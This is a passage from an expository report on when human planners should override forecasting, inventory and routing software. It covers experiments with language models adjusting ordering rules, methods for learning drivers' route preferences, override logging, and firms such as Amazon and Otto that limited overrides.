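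Balakrishnan and colleagues tested online whether people give an algorithm's predictions a constant weight. Participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see the algorithm's predictions. They tended to use a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

A second experiment tested feature transparency, which means showing people what data an algorithm uses without necessarily explaining how. This cut prediction error by 25%. If the depot's planner sees that the forecast uses past sales, the day of the week and the temperature, she can tell that it leaves out the fair and add all 100 crates. If it also uses a calendar of local events, she should probably leave the forecast alone.

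A third experiment discouraged participants from averaging and encouraged them to depart from the algorithm only to account for their private information. Error fell by 34%. A firm could try something similar by asking planners "How many crates will the fair add?" instead of "What is your forecast?"

These gains may be smaller at work, where planners also have to judge whether their information is true. Planners may not ask for the most useful kind of transparency. In the survey by Heider and colleagues, only four of 11 planners wanted the standard display to show the developers' assumptions, which are probably the closest match to a list of features.

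### Promotions and hype

Planners often receive extra information as a mixture of facts, guesses and salesmanship. In *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting*, Sroginis (2021) recreated this mixture in experiments modelled on a British retailer. She later published the first experiment with Robert Fildes and Nikolaos Kourentzes. Experiments since 1985 had shown that contextual information can improve sales forecasts, but their participants had no statistical forecast to start from. Sroginis gave participants a statistical forecast along with statements about promotions, market research findings and hype. The participants didn't know how reliable any of it was.

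Participants relied mainly on the model's forecast and showed some ability to pick out useful information, but they also tended to react to hype. This reaction supports Fildes and Goodwin's suspicion that enthusiastic colleagues are one reason planners raise forecasts too far. Company records couldn't establish that because they don't include what colleagues said.

Sroginis then tested whether it helps planners to assess each piece of information separately. At the depot, a planner might read that juice will be on offer, that a survey found growing interest in it and that the sales team expects it to be a sensation. She might add 150 crates if she has to enter a single adjustment. If she enters one for each piece of information instead, she might add 80 crates for the offer, because the last offer sold that many extra, 10 for the survey and none for the sales team's prediction.

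Breaking the information down led to better forecasts. It also led participants to make fewer and smaller adjustments, whichever statistical forecast they started from. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from discouraging adjustments in general rather than from helping people weigh the evidence.

At the retailer, planners could also add variables for promotions and special events to the forecasting model. One change can improve the forecasts for many products at once. The company's records showed that planners could identify important events, but they added variables inconsistently and too often, and the changes helped less than Sroginis had expected.

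### A language model in the planner's seat

A language model can also override an ordering rule. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu, Ma and Peng tested this on 1,320 inventory problems, each following one product for about 50 weeks. They generated artificial demand for 720 problems and used H&M's 2019 clothing sales as demand for the other 600. Depending on the problem, orders arrive immediately, after four weeks or after an unpredictable delay. When the delay is unpredictable, some orders never arrive.

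The standard rule sets a target that covers expected demand until the order arrives, plus a safety margin that depends on costs. It then orders

target − stock on hand − stock in transit

up to a cap. The rule gives every past week equal weight and ignores dates and product descriptions, both of which the language model can read.

A method's score is its profit divided by the profit from meeting all demand with no stock ever left over. If that benchmark profit is $4,000, a method that earns $2,000 scores 0.5. Losses count as zero profit.

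The ordering rule scored 0.445 on its own. The score rose to 0.538 when Google's Gemini 3 Flash could override the rule's orders, to 0.514 with Grok 4.1 Fast, and to only 0.461 with GPT-5 Mini. Baek and colleagues think GPT-5 Mini tended to ignore the rule's recommendations.

Gemini helped by responding to changes that the rule could not represent. In one artificial problem, demand doubled from about 100 to 200 a week, and Gemini raised its forecast within two weeks. It also forecast strong swimwear sales in spring and weak sales in November. For one strap top, the rule recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units in transit. Gemini inferred that several shipments were lost, reduced the figure to 390 and ordered 210.

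Gemini also treated random variation as a pattern. In a problem where average demand stayed at 100, its output described one week's demand of 145 as a shift and forecast about 145 again. Demand over the next five weeks was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. Gemini also responded too weakly to costs. When running out became far more expensive relative to holding stock, the share of weeks that ended with leftover stock rose only from 67% to 74%. Setting orders exactly by the costs would have meant trying to raise that share from 50% to 95%, although delivery delays make that impossible in some of the problems.

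#### Changing the input or the order

The researchers also tested input adjustments by having Gemini estimate demand and delivery time, which the rule then used to compute the order. Because the problems and the model were the same, this is close to the comparison that wasn't possible in the car-parts experiments, though with a language model in place of the merchants. The averages below come from scores that *SabreAgent* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recomputed from the published results.

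| Method | Delivery time fixed | Orders delayed or lost | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.445 |
| Gemini alone | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.494 |
| Gemini changes the rule's inputs | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.501 |
| Gemini changes the rule's order | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.538 |

Input adjustments did slightly better when delivery times were fixed, because the rule was good at turning a forecast into an order. Output overrides did much better when shipments could be lost. The rule had no input for marking a shipment as lost, so Gemini could fully correct the mistake only by changing the order.

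### What the students added

Baek and colleagues then ran a classroom experiment with 69 participants and three problems, about managing swimwear, a blazer and trousers. Each participant was randomly assigned a different form of help for each product. Some didn't finish, which left 187 results.

| Who makes the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.376 |
| Rule, then student | 0.466 |
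| Rule, then language model | 0.482 |
| Rule, then language model, with a student's guidance every four weeks | 0.464 |
| Rule, then language model, then student | 0.534 |

Students did better than both the rule and the language model, and both gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. They did best when they saw both recommendations and the model's reasons, then placed the order themselves. Giving the model occasional guidance was less useful and may have lowered its score slightly. Baek and colleagues note that a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance might change this.

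The students and the model mostly detected the same kinds of patterns, such as seasons and jumps in demand. The students helped most clearly with the trousers, where a quarter of orders never arrived. The model sometimes failed to account for these losses and used the rule's count of stock in transit, so students ordered more than it recommended. One student who was guiding the model advised it to "ignore the in-transit inventory". The model's written reasons may have helped students catch such mistakes, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the recommended number.

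#### Who benefited

A higher average could result from weak students copying the model while strong ones ignored it, so it doesn't show that any student outperformed both the model and their own unaided work. The researchers couldn't check this for individual students because nobody played the same problem both with and without the model.

They compared the two groups' distributions instead. For each student who worked without the language model, they took the better of her score and the model's. If 70% of these scores are at or below 0.5, but only 30% of students who worked with the model score that low, then at least 40% of people must benefit from the combination, however individuals are matched across the groups. The largest such gap at any score gives a minimum share of people who benefit, which was 60% for the swimwear, 30% for the blazer and 36% for the trousers.

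These minimums are probably too high, because each group had only about 20 students and the largest gap between two small groups is usually above zero by chance alone. The average gain over the better of student and model was clear only for the swimwear problem. Across the three problems it was about 0.02, compared with a gain of 0.05 over the model's average score. So about 0.03 of the 0.05 would have been produced if every student had simply known whether to rely on herself or on the model.

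#### An exception to the usual result

Baek and colleagues contrast their result with a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which found that teams of people and AI often fail to outperform the better of the two working alone. This test is demanding because a team can fail it even when the AI helps the person. If a person scores 0.4 alone, the AI 0.6 and the two together 0.55, the person does better with the AI's help, but the firm would do better using the AI alone.

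One classroom experiment doesn't overturn a review of many studies, and its conditions may have been favourable. The students and the model scored almost the same separately (0.466 and 0.482), and they didn't always make the same mistakes. Combining two forecasters works best under these conditions, as the arithmetic of averaging shows. When the AI is much more accurate than the person, the person's changes can lower accuracy more.

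A firm could also divide cases between people and the AI instead of having people review every one. In their fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues found it best to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases.

### A better rule without a planner

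The three language models in the inventory experiment are no longer the strongest available. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tested 18 newer models on running a simulated online business. GPT-5.6 Sol turned a stake of 100,000 into about 1.43 million but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. In another year-long shop simulation, *MerchantBench* (2026), the best of eight language models ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. Both simulations involve much more than ordering stock, so they don't show how well a newer model would override an ordering rule.

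A newer result on the original 1,320 problems matters more for overrides. Liu and colleagues, who work at the Chinese retailer JD.com, wrote a better rule that uses no language model and scored 0.618. Its gain over the standard rule was nearly twice that of Gemini's overrides. Adding two components that a language model had designed in advance raised the score to 0.631. These were a seasonal sales curve for each product and a form of ordering rule for problems in which orders could disappear.

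The new system uses formulas to do much of what Gemini and the students did by reasoning. It gives more weight to forecasting methods that have worked well recently, so it adapts when demand shifts, and it uses stock movements to estimate how often orders get lost. It also corrects an error in the standard rule, which treats demand that arrives when the shelf is empty as if it had used up stock. Customers who leave without buying don't use up the next delivery, so the standard rule can order too much.

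The standard rule was a weak baseline. Liu and colleagues calculated that a single stock target for each problem, chosen with hindsight, would have scored 0.589, higher than any of the published methods. The overrides partly compensated for poor software, as Fildes and colleagues suspected planners' overrides did in the four-company study. Nobody has tested whether students could improve on the new rule. The new rule's score may be somewhat inflated, because the developers had some information about the benchmark while designing the system.

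*Automated Design of Inventory Policy with Large Language Models* (2026) also uses language models to write ordering rules, and compares them with optimized versions of standard rules. People can test such a rule on many problems before using it to place real orders, whereas a planner's override in a given week doesn't get that test. However, a rule written in advance can't include news that arrives later, such as a call about a street fair.

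### From students to planners

The classroom experiment shows that people can improve on software even when they have no private information, since the language model could read the same product descriptions, dates and sales. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that better students happened to get better help. But the students weren't playing for money or grades, and each managed one product at a time. Planners who make thousands of forecasts each week, like those at the retailer in the four-company study, can't give each product as much thought as a student can, so the gain from human attention may not carry over to their work.

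The game also removed some common sources of error. Students saw how many customers had wanted a product even after it sold out, so they couldn't confuse sales with demand, as Özdemir and Tenhiälä suspected supermarket staff did. They had no sales team pressing them for a higher number.

Experience may not protect planners from the errors seen in laboratories. In Fahimnia and colleagues' experiment, most of the participants whose forecasts drifted towards stock targets were experienced forecasters, and the professionals in Logg and colleagues' study made less use of good advice than novices did. But experienced planners have sources of information that a game leaves out. The students had to infer from stock figures that a shipment of trousers was lost, whereas a planner could ask the supplier.

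## Tests of learning planners' knowledge from their past decisions

A planner who makes the same change to the software's routes every afternoon probably has the same reason each time. If someone added that reason to the model, she could stop making the change. Asking her may not reveal it, because van der Krogt and colleagues found that people often forget to mention constraints until they see a bad schedule. Researchers have therefore tried to infer what planners know from their past decisions. They usually test a method by fitting it to part of a company's records and measuring how well it predicts the decisions in the rest.

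### From choices to costs

Inverse optimization runs an optimizer's calculation backwards. It starts with past decisions and looks for costs that would have made them the best ones.

Suppose the depot's software recommends a 48 km route that passes a school at closing time, and the planner repeatedly picks a 52 km route that avoids it. If she is trying to minimise some cost, passing the school must be at least as bad to her as driving another 4 km. Her choices on other days narrow this down:

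| Day | Extra distance to avoid the school | Her choice | Implied penalty for passing the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4 km | Avoids it | At least 4 km |
| Tuesday | 6 km | Avoids it | At least 6 km |
| Wednesday | 9 km | Drives past | At most 9 km |
| Thursday | 5 km | Drives past | At most 5 km |

The first three days imply a penalty between 6 and 9 km, but her choice on Thursday contradicts the one on Tuesday. Inverse optimization then finds the penalty that makes her choices least wasteful in total. Any penalty from 5 to 6 km does this, because her choices then total only 1 km more than the best ones over the four days. But if the school was closed on Thursday, the correct penalty is still 6 to 9 km, but it applies only in term time. The calculation can't find this unless the data include the school calendar.

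Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, give a general formulation. On day i, the planner faces a situation s_i, such as the list of stops, and chooses a plan x_i from the set of allowed plans X(s_i). Her cost for a plan x is

cost(x) = θ·x + h(s_i, x)

Here h is the part of the cost that the modeller specifies, such as distance, and θ contains the unknown weights, such as the penalty for passing the school. The aim is to find weights of zero or more for which

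cost(x_i) ≤ cost(x) for every x in X(s_i), on every day i

Real planners are never this consistent, so the method minimises the average amount by which they miss the condition. If all the costs are unknown, it can do this by setting every weight to zero, which gives all plans the same cost and makes every past decision optimal. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues avoid this by requiring the chosen route to beat each alternative by a margin that grows with the number of road links on which the two routes differ.

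The algorithm takes one past route at a time and solves the routing problem with the current weights and the margin. It then raises the weights of links that only the solver used and lowers the weights of links that only the driver used. After many repetitions, the solver's routes resemble the drivers'.

### A small company's delivery plans

Canoy and Guns (2019), in *Vehicle routing by learning from historical solutions*, worked with a small transport company whose planners heavily modified the software's routes or reused an old plan that had worked. Their method counts how often each stop followed another in past plans. If vans leaving the bakery went next to the kiosk eight times and to the café twice, the probabilities are 80% and 20%. The method gives each link a weight equal to the negative logarithm of its probability, here 0.22 and 1.61. The plan with the lowest total weight is the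 most probable one, and ordinary routing software can find it.

Canoy, Bucarey and colleagues (2021), in *Learn-n-Route*, improved the method and tested it on the same company's 201 daily plans. They trained it on roughly the first three-quarters, then predicted the rest one at a time, adding each real plan to the training data before predicting the next. They also tried mixing the learned probabilities with ones based on distance.

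| Method | Stops assigned to the wrong van | Planners' links missing from the prediction | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 43.7% | 73.8% | 395 km |
| 20% preferences, 80% distance | 19.7% | 22.5% | 413 km |
| Preferences only | 17.0% | 19.5% | 421 km |
| Planners' actual plans | – | – | 412 km |

Learning from old plans brought the predictions much closer to what the planners did. But routes based on preferences alone were 9 km longer than the planners' own, so the method copied their detours without learning when a detour was too long. Canoy and colleagues recommend the 20% mix, which predicts almost as well and matches the planners' distance.

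The most accurate version gave recent plans far more weight than old ones. With the settings the researchers used, about 70% of the weight in the counts fell on the latest plan. They also grouped plans by day of the week, so the method came close to copying the previous week's plan for the same day, as the planners often did themselves. This is useful for saving planners work, but the good match with their plans is weak evidence that the method had learned why they preferred those routes.

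The planners' routes were about 17 km a day longer than the distance-only plans. The extra distance may have made deliveries punctual and given drivers a decent place to stop for lunch, or it may have been waste. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities because it scores only similarity to the planners' routes.

### Predicting Amazon's drivers

Amazon gives its delivery drivers computed routes, which they often change because they know where to park and which streets are slow. In 2021 it held a public contest to predict the order in which experienced drivers visit their stops. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which cover 9,184 routes from 2018 in five American metropolitan areas. Contestants could learn from 6,112 of these routes, which averaged 148 stops, and Amazon kept the other 3,072 for evaluation.

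The score for each route was

sequence deviation × normalised travel-time edit distance / number of edits

Sequence deviation measures how far the predicted order of stops departs from the driver's. The edit distance measures the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other, with larger penalties for stops that are further apart. Dividing this distance by the number of edits gives the average penalty per edit, which is small for swapping two houses on the same street, and a perfect match scores 0.

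*Just Passing Through*, by Cook, Held and Helsgaun, describes how their team won with a score of 0.0248. The team, specialists in traditional optimization, used local search, which starts with a complete route and repeatedly improves it with small changes. They inspected past routes and found that drivers tended to finish one group of stops before starting the next, and that some groups usually came before others. Their program added a penalty whenever a proposed route broke these patterns.

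A team from MIT came second, and Arslan and Abay (2021) came third. Both teams looked for rules in the drivers' behaviour and discouraged routes that broke those rules by multiplying the travel times between certain zones. Wu, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*, instead trained a model to predict the next zone from the zones already visited, then used a standard solver to order the stops within each zone.

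| Method | Score on evaluation routes |
|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues: local search with penalties | 0.0248 |
| Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues: inverse optimization plus patterns found by hand | 0.0302 |
| MIT team: adjusted travel times | 0.0353 |
| Wu and colleagues: predicted zone sequences | 0.0374 |
| Arslan and Abay: adjusted travel times | 0.0391 |
| Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues: general inverse optimization | 0.0535 |

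For comparison, Wu and colleagues found that a model trained only to find short tours scored 0.11 on the training routes. Learning from drivers helped, but the best methods relied on people spotting patterns in the data. Those patterns account for most of the difference between the two inverse optimization scores, although the better version also used an improved algorithm. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues published those scores two years after the contest and could draw on what the contestants had found, so their result isn't quite comparable with a prize-winner's.

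The winning program did somewhat worse on new routes than on familiar ones. *Local Search with Learned Constraints for Last Mile Routing* reports a mean score of 0.0199 on 1,107 training routes and a median of 0.0075, so a minority of badly predicted routes caused much of the error. A model can also get a low score despite making many small mistakes. The inverse optimization model that scored 0.0302 put about 32% of zones in the wrong position, usually near the right one.

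#### Whose knowledge was it?

The order of the zones mattered most. When Wu and colleagues kept the drivers' zone order and let an ordinary solver arrange the stops within each zone, the score on the training routes was 0.0116. With the zones in alphabetical order, it was 0.08.

But Amazon itself had drawn the zones and given them codes such as C-17.3D. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues found that drivers tended to move between zones whose codes differed by a single letter or number. Wu and colleagues noticed that the same code could refer to places in different cities, yet training separate models for different locations hardly changed the score. Knowledge of parking and slow streets is local, so it can't explain much of a pattern that holds across cities.

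Cook and colleagues suggest that the broad features of the routes probably came from Amazon's algorithms and drivers made local adjustments. Amazon did not release the computed routes, so contestants couldn't separate the drivers' changes from the algorithms' output. A contestant could have scored well mostly by reconstructing Amazon's software, which would reveal little about what the software lacks.

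### Patterns in a railroad's records

Sometimes a firm has good cost data but knows that something is missing from it. *Capturing incomplete information in resource allocation problems through numerical patterns* (Marar and Powell, 2009) keeps the cost model and adds patterns from past decisions, such as how often dispatchers used a resource in a particular way. The paper tests the method on data from a large freight railroad.

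One way to combine costs with patterns is to charge the optimizer for departing from past practice. Suppose dispatchers have put a heavy locomotive on 90 of every 100 coal trains, although a lighter one costs $50 less per train. The cost model doesn't include whatever makes them prefer the heavy one. If x is the number of trains that get a heavy locomotive, the optimizer could minimise

50x + (90 − x)²

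The best choice is x = 65. Without the second term, the optimizer would use no heavy locomotives. If the saving were $10 a train, it would choose x = 85. The pattern therefore acts as a preference that large savings can outweigh, unlike a rule requiring heavy locomotives on every coal train.

It is hard to decide how heavily to penalize the optimizer for departing from planners' past decisions. A low penalty lets it assign light locomotives to a steep hill that only heavy ones can climb, while a high penalty makes it keep an expensive habit. Comparing the results with past decisions can't show which penalty is right, because the highest one will always produce the closest match.

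### Asking only for the adjustment

Before each decision, firms can also ask planners what they know, in a form the software can use. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) proposes asking experts for a "private information adjustment", meaning how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for facts it doesn't use. Traditionally, experts are asked for their whole forecast.

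Ibrahim and Kim (2019), in *Is Expert Input Valuable?*, used a hospital's data to study whether and how physicians' input should enter predictions of how long an operation will take, comparing three families of models. Suppose the software predicts 120 minutes, and the surgeon knows that scar tissue will slow her down. To give a full forecast, she also has to estimate the routine part of the operation, which the software can already do. If she says 170 minutes, that number doesn't show whether she expects 50 minutes of delay, or 30 minutes of delay in an operation she would otherwise have put at 140.

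Suppose that private information typically changes the duration by 20 minutes (a variance of 400). The surgeon's estimate of that change has an error variance of 100, and her estimate of the routine part has an error variance of 400. The damping formula then gives the best fraction of her answer to apply:

| Question | Error variance of the implied adjustment | Best fraction to apply | Typical error that remains |
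|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 minutes |
| How long will it take? | 500 | 44% | 15 minutes |
| How much should the prediction change? | 100 | 80% | 9 minutes |

These figures leave out unforeseeable delays. They illustrate the main theoretical result of *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, that asking for the adjustment is more accurate because people's judgement contains random error. If the surgeon judged the routine part with perfect consistency, the software could subtract it and both questions would work equally well.

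The advantage in practice depends on how erratic the experts are and whether they know what the software already takes into account. Balakrishnan and colleagues' 2026 experiments support asking people for adjustments and showing them what data the algorithm uses.

### Turning a written reason into a constraint

Planners often explain an override in a few words, such as "School Lane is hopeless after three". Language models might turn such notes into constraints. *Constraint-aware Path Planning from Natural Language Instructions Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that takes a routing request in plain text, matches it to a library of known problem types, fills in the constraints and the objective, and checks the solutions it generates. This could save a small firm from hiring someone to formulate each new problem.

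But a language model can identify a constraint and still produce a plan that violates it. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) tested a method that infers a plan's constraints from messages about failed checks, using 50 travel-planning requests. With a small language model, Qwen3-4B, the method identified all the constraints in 84% of cases, but only 16% of the final plans passed every check. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 86% and 90%. A firm could avoid much of this problem by having the language model write the constraints and an ordinary optimizer make the plan.

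Neither system learned from planners' explanations of their overrides, which would probably be harder to learn from. A traveller states what she wants in her request, and the benchmark reports which checks a plan has failed. A firm can't tell from the planner's note whether School Lane is impassable or just slow, or whether the problem continues during the holidays. Before adopting a constraint, the firm could rerun past days with it and see whether the new plans match other overrides without spoiling recommendations that planners had accepted.

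### What past decisions can't teach

Past plans contain too few examples of rare stops and events to learn from. At the transport company, 30 of the 73 stops appeared in ten or fewer of the 201 plans. For a new stop, the learned probabilities are the same for every possible next stop, so the method has to rely on distance. A year of the depot's records contains one street fair, and an algorithm can't tell from one unusual Saturday whether to expect another.

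Constraints that planners can negotiate cause a different problem. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues assume the modeller knows the constraints and has to infer only the costs. If a scheduler phones a customer and arranges to deliver two hours late, her plan misses the deadline recorded in the data. No set of costs can make that plan optimal, because the model doesn't allow it.

Algorithms trained on planners' decisions learn the planners' habits along with their knowledge. Wu and colleagues mention that drivers like to repeat familiar routes. A method trained on the decisions of Zara's country managers would presumably have learned to clear stock too early, and it would have looked accurate on decisions held back for testing because the managers kept clearing it early. The rule learned from supermarket managers was more convincing because the researchers also checked its effect on workload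 and inventory. Canoy and Guns recommend human oversight to avoid unwanted bias.

Amazon rated the quality of each training route as high, medium or low, using information on delivery problems, productivity, and the experience of drivers and customers. Only 102 routes were rated low, and all the evaluation routes were rated high. This makes it less likely that contestants learned from bad routes, but a good route can still contain an unnecessary detour. The contest didn't test whether drivers would finish sooner if they followed the predicted routes.

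A firm's records also become less informative once it starts using a learned model. When planners accept the model's suggestions, they add examples of what it already recommends, so an old habit can look better supported each month even if nobody has reconsidered it.

### What an override log should record

Most of these problems are easier to handle if the firm records more than the final decision. Amazon's data contain the stops, parcels, travel times and completed sequence for each route, but not the recommended route or the driver's reasons for changing it. A more useful log would include the following.

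| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| The recommendation and the data behind it, saved before anyone changes them | Separates the planner's contribution from the software's |
| Recommendations that planners accepted | Shows when a supposed cost or constraint did not matter |
| The planner's decision and what people finally carried out | Catches later changes, such as a driver swapping two stops |
| A reason from a short list, with room for a note | Distinguishes wrong data, missing constraints, news and preferences |
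| When the reason applies and when it expires | Keeps a temporary problem from becoming a permanent rule |
| The expected effect, such as "+100 crates" | Gives the software an adjustment it can use and later check |
| The outcome, including unmet demand and delays | Helps the firm find habits that do harm |

Accepted recommendations are easy to leave out of a log because the planner changed nothing, but they help test whether planners know something that isn't in the software's data. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) proposes checking whether experts can distinguish between cases that the algorithm can't. Suppose the depot's software had the same data on 40 evenings and forecast 500 crates each time. If demand averaged 560 on the 10 evenings when the planner raised the forecast and 480 on the other 30, she probably knew something that wasn't in the data. A log of only the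 10 overrides couldn't show this, because demand might have averaged 560 on the other evenings too.

Planners need to enter their reasons quickly and at the time of the decision. If the form is long, they will pick whatever reason is at the top. If they fill it in at the end of the week, they may invent a good explanation for a choice they hardly remember. None of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed recorded reasons effectively.

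For the school route, a few fields would be enough: "recommended 48 km, chose 52 km, school traffic, weekdays 15:00 to 15:30, term time only". A developer could then ask the planner how long a detour is worth making and add the penalty after one override. The planner's decision on the Thursday in the school holidays would no longer look like a contradiction.

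## Reports from firms that limited or removed overrides

Once the software accounts for a planner's usual reasons for overriding it, a firm may decide she no longer needs to approve every recommendation. The firm can then remove overrides, let her change only the recommendations the software flags as exceptions, or let her change any recommendation within a fixed limit. For example, the depot's software might recommend 500 crates of juice on the day of a street fair when the planner knows the shops want 600.

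| Design | Example of a rule | Result on the day of the fair |
|---|---|---|
| No override | The load goes straight to the pickers | The vans carry 500 crates |
| Exceptions only | The planner sees loads that differ from last week's by over 20% | Nobody reviews the juice, because 500 is a normal load |
| Fixed limit | The planner can change any load by up to 10% | The vans carry 550 crates |

Most accounts of firms that limited or removed overrides come from journalists, company researchers and, in one case, a lawsuit. Unlike the car-parts retailer that cancelled vetoes at random, these firms rarely kept a comparison group in which people could still override. Successes are also more likely to be published, since a firm has little reason to announce that it restored its planners' overrides.

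### Amazon's "Hands off the Wheel"

Amazon's vendor managers used to decide how much of a brand's stock each warehouse should hold, negotiate the price and place the orders. The company began trying to automate this work in 2012, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. Textbook machine-learning methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million, many of which sold only occasionally. The developers tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with what happened when people placed them.

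The forecasts first appeared as advice in the vendor managers' software. In 2015, the project became Hands off the Wheel, and senior managers set high targets for the share of retail decisions that staff should leave entirely to the system. They discouraged manual changes, some of which needed a category manager's approval.

According to *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times, Amazon managers could at first easily override the software to order more of a brand's products if the brand told them about a coming marketing blitz. Later, anyone who overrode the software had to justify it, and the pressure to automate made staff reluctant to do so.

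Asking for a reason should discourage overrides based on hunches more than well-founded ones, because a manager who has a supplier's email can easily explain her change. But the targets penalised good and bad overrides equally.

Amazon now received some of its suppliers' knowledge through an online portal. Brands that wanted to run a short sale had once called their vendor manager, but by about 2016 they entered the offer in the portal, which determined whether Amazon wanted it and how many units it would buy. Such a portal can record a price and a quantity, but it may have no place for a supplier to mention that a rival product is about to be withdrawn. Other knowledge left with staff such as Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager until 2016, who started a company that helps brands sell on Amazon.

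Amazon (2020) said the aim was to reassign people to build new products. *What Happened To Amazon’s Employees After AI Automated Their Work* (Kantrowitz, 2022) also reports that employees moved into new roles instead of being fired en masse, although the Bloomberg report mentions a rare round of layoffs in 2018.

Kwon called the software "a better model", but neither the book excerpt nor the Bloomberg report gives figures comparing its accuracy or profit with the staff's. Bloomberg reports operating margins of 10% for Amazon's marketplace and 5% for its retail business, but the difference doesn't show how well the ordering software performed, because outside sellers own the stock and set the prices on the marketplace.

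A supplier could also pay for an override. *How mechanism design theory helps optimize Amazon-vendor collaboration* describes a system in which an algorithm plans Amazon's orders and the supplier can propose a different plan if it covers the extra cost to Amazon. Suppose a supplier wants to ship 1,000 units this week instead of 600, and taking the extra 400 early would cost Amazon $80. The supplier would propose this only if it gained more than $80 from the change. This discourages suppliers from exaggerating, which was a risk when they dealt with the car-parts buyers.

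### Orders that nobody reviews

Otto, a German online retailer, let software buy about 200,000 items a month from other brands with no human intervention, according to an Economist article republished by BusinessMirror (2017). The software predicted what customers would buy from 200 variables, including past sales, searches on Otto's website and the weather. Because no one adjusted the orders, news about a brand could affect them only once it showed up in one of those variables.

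Boyden, a recruitment firm that summarises the same article, reports that Otto cut surplus stock by a fifth and returns by more than 2 million items a year. Otto was also using the forecasts to order goods before customers did, so the improvement may have come from stocking products differently as well as from removing people from the decisions. Otto part-owned Blue Yonder, which made the software, so it stood to gain from good publicity.

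More recent tests may not include people. *ORPR* (2025) reports a 30-day experiment in September 2025 at JD.com, where a new model ordered stock for some combinations of product and warehouse while the existing algorithm handled the rest. The comparison can show which algorithm is better, but not what a planner would have added to either. The researchers also couldn't measure stockout losses accurately from sales records.

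### Planning without manual touches

Consultants call this way of working touchless planning. Supply Chain Xchange, a trade magazine, describes it as planners guiding the system instead of making every decision. The magazine says it appeals to firms partly because they want daily forecasts for individual stores, and there are too many of these to check by hand. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, predicts that 70% of large organisations will use AI-based forecasting by 2030.

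IT-Online's *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth* (2026) reports another Gartner prediction, that by 2030 only 5% of organisations automating their planning will let software make at least 10% of their planning decisions on its own. Money isn't the main obstacle. In Gartner's survey of 243 senior leaders at large firms in late 2025, 83% said their firms had spent at least $3 million on automating planning.

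This is somewhat at odds with a third Gartner prediction, for 2031, reported in MHL News' *AI to Resolve 60% of Supply Chain Disruptions Without Humans*. Handling disruptions is arguably harder to automate than handling routine orders. In the same article, Gartner advises restricting full automation to low-risk decisions for now and preparing for rapid human intervention when it fails.

Gartner (2025) also recommends fully automating only tasks where human intervention adds limited value. That is sensible, but a firm has to measure how much value intervention adds before it can follow the advice.

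Some newer AI systems leave final approval to a person. In *Flowr* (2026), a design for large supermarket chains, software drafts the deliveries from a distribution centre to each shop, and a person approves them before loading. Coordinators previously planned these deliveries in spreadsheets. *Rethinking Supply Chain Planning* (2025) reports that an AI assistant for replenishment planners cut weekly analysis time by about 40% and raised the stock fulfilment rate by 2–3%. Approval may add little if one person must approve hundreds of deliveries at once. Great Britain's bulk dispatch of batteries presents the same difficulty.

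### Choosing the exceptions

The simplest way to choose exceptions is with written rules, such as sending a planner every order above $10,000. Anaplan sells planning software that uses rules to separate orders that can go out automatically from those a planner must review. Such rules select large or unusual orders, which aren't necessarily the ones a planner can improve.

In *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making*, Imdahl (2023) presented a method for predicting where a planner will help, based on a 2022 working paper with Schmidt and Hoberg. Planners in the study had to review every order proposal but changed only 3.5% of them, and about 40% of those changes seem to have improved the result. The researchers trained a model on these records to estimate the probability q that a planner would improve a given order.

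Let p be the value of an improvement, s the average cost when a reviewed order isn't improved, and c the cost of the planner's time. Reviewing an order is worthwhile if

q × p − (1 − q) × s − c > 0

which is the same as

q > (s + c) / (p + s)

Suppose the planner saves $99 when she improves an order and loses only $1 on average when she doesn't, because she leaves most of those orders unchanged. Each review also takes $1 of her time. The threshold is then 2/100, so she should see any order she has more than a 2% chance of improving.

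With thresholds set this way, the method automated more than 70% of orders. Planners changed 5.9% of the remaining orders, and 47% of those changes were improvements. For 10,000 proposals with exactly 70% automated, Imdahl's percentages imply roughly the following.

| | Planner reviews everything | Planner reviews flagged orders |
|---|---|---|
| Orders reviewed | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Orders changed | 350 | 177 |
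| Changes that helped | 140 | 83 |
| Changes that didn't help | 210 | 94 |

The firm avoids 116 unhelpful changes and 7,000 reviews but gives up 57 useful changes. If those 57 include the order that keeps a production line running, the firm could lose more than it gains. The threshold gives every improvement equal value, so it can't account for a rare, expensive case unless the firm varies p by order.

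#### Facts that never trigger a flag

Software can calculate q only from the data it has. If two Saturdays look identical in the depot's records, they get the same q, even if a shop owner has called the planner about a fair on one of them. The model may learn that the planner often improves juice orders on Saturdays in June and flag all of those orders, but sales and stock data don't show which days she got a call.

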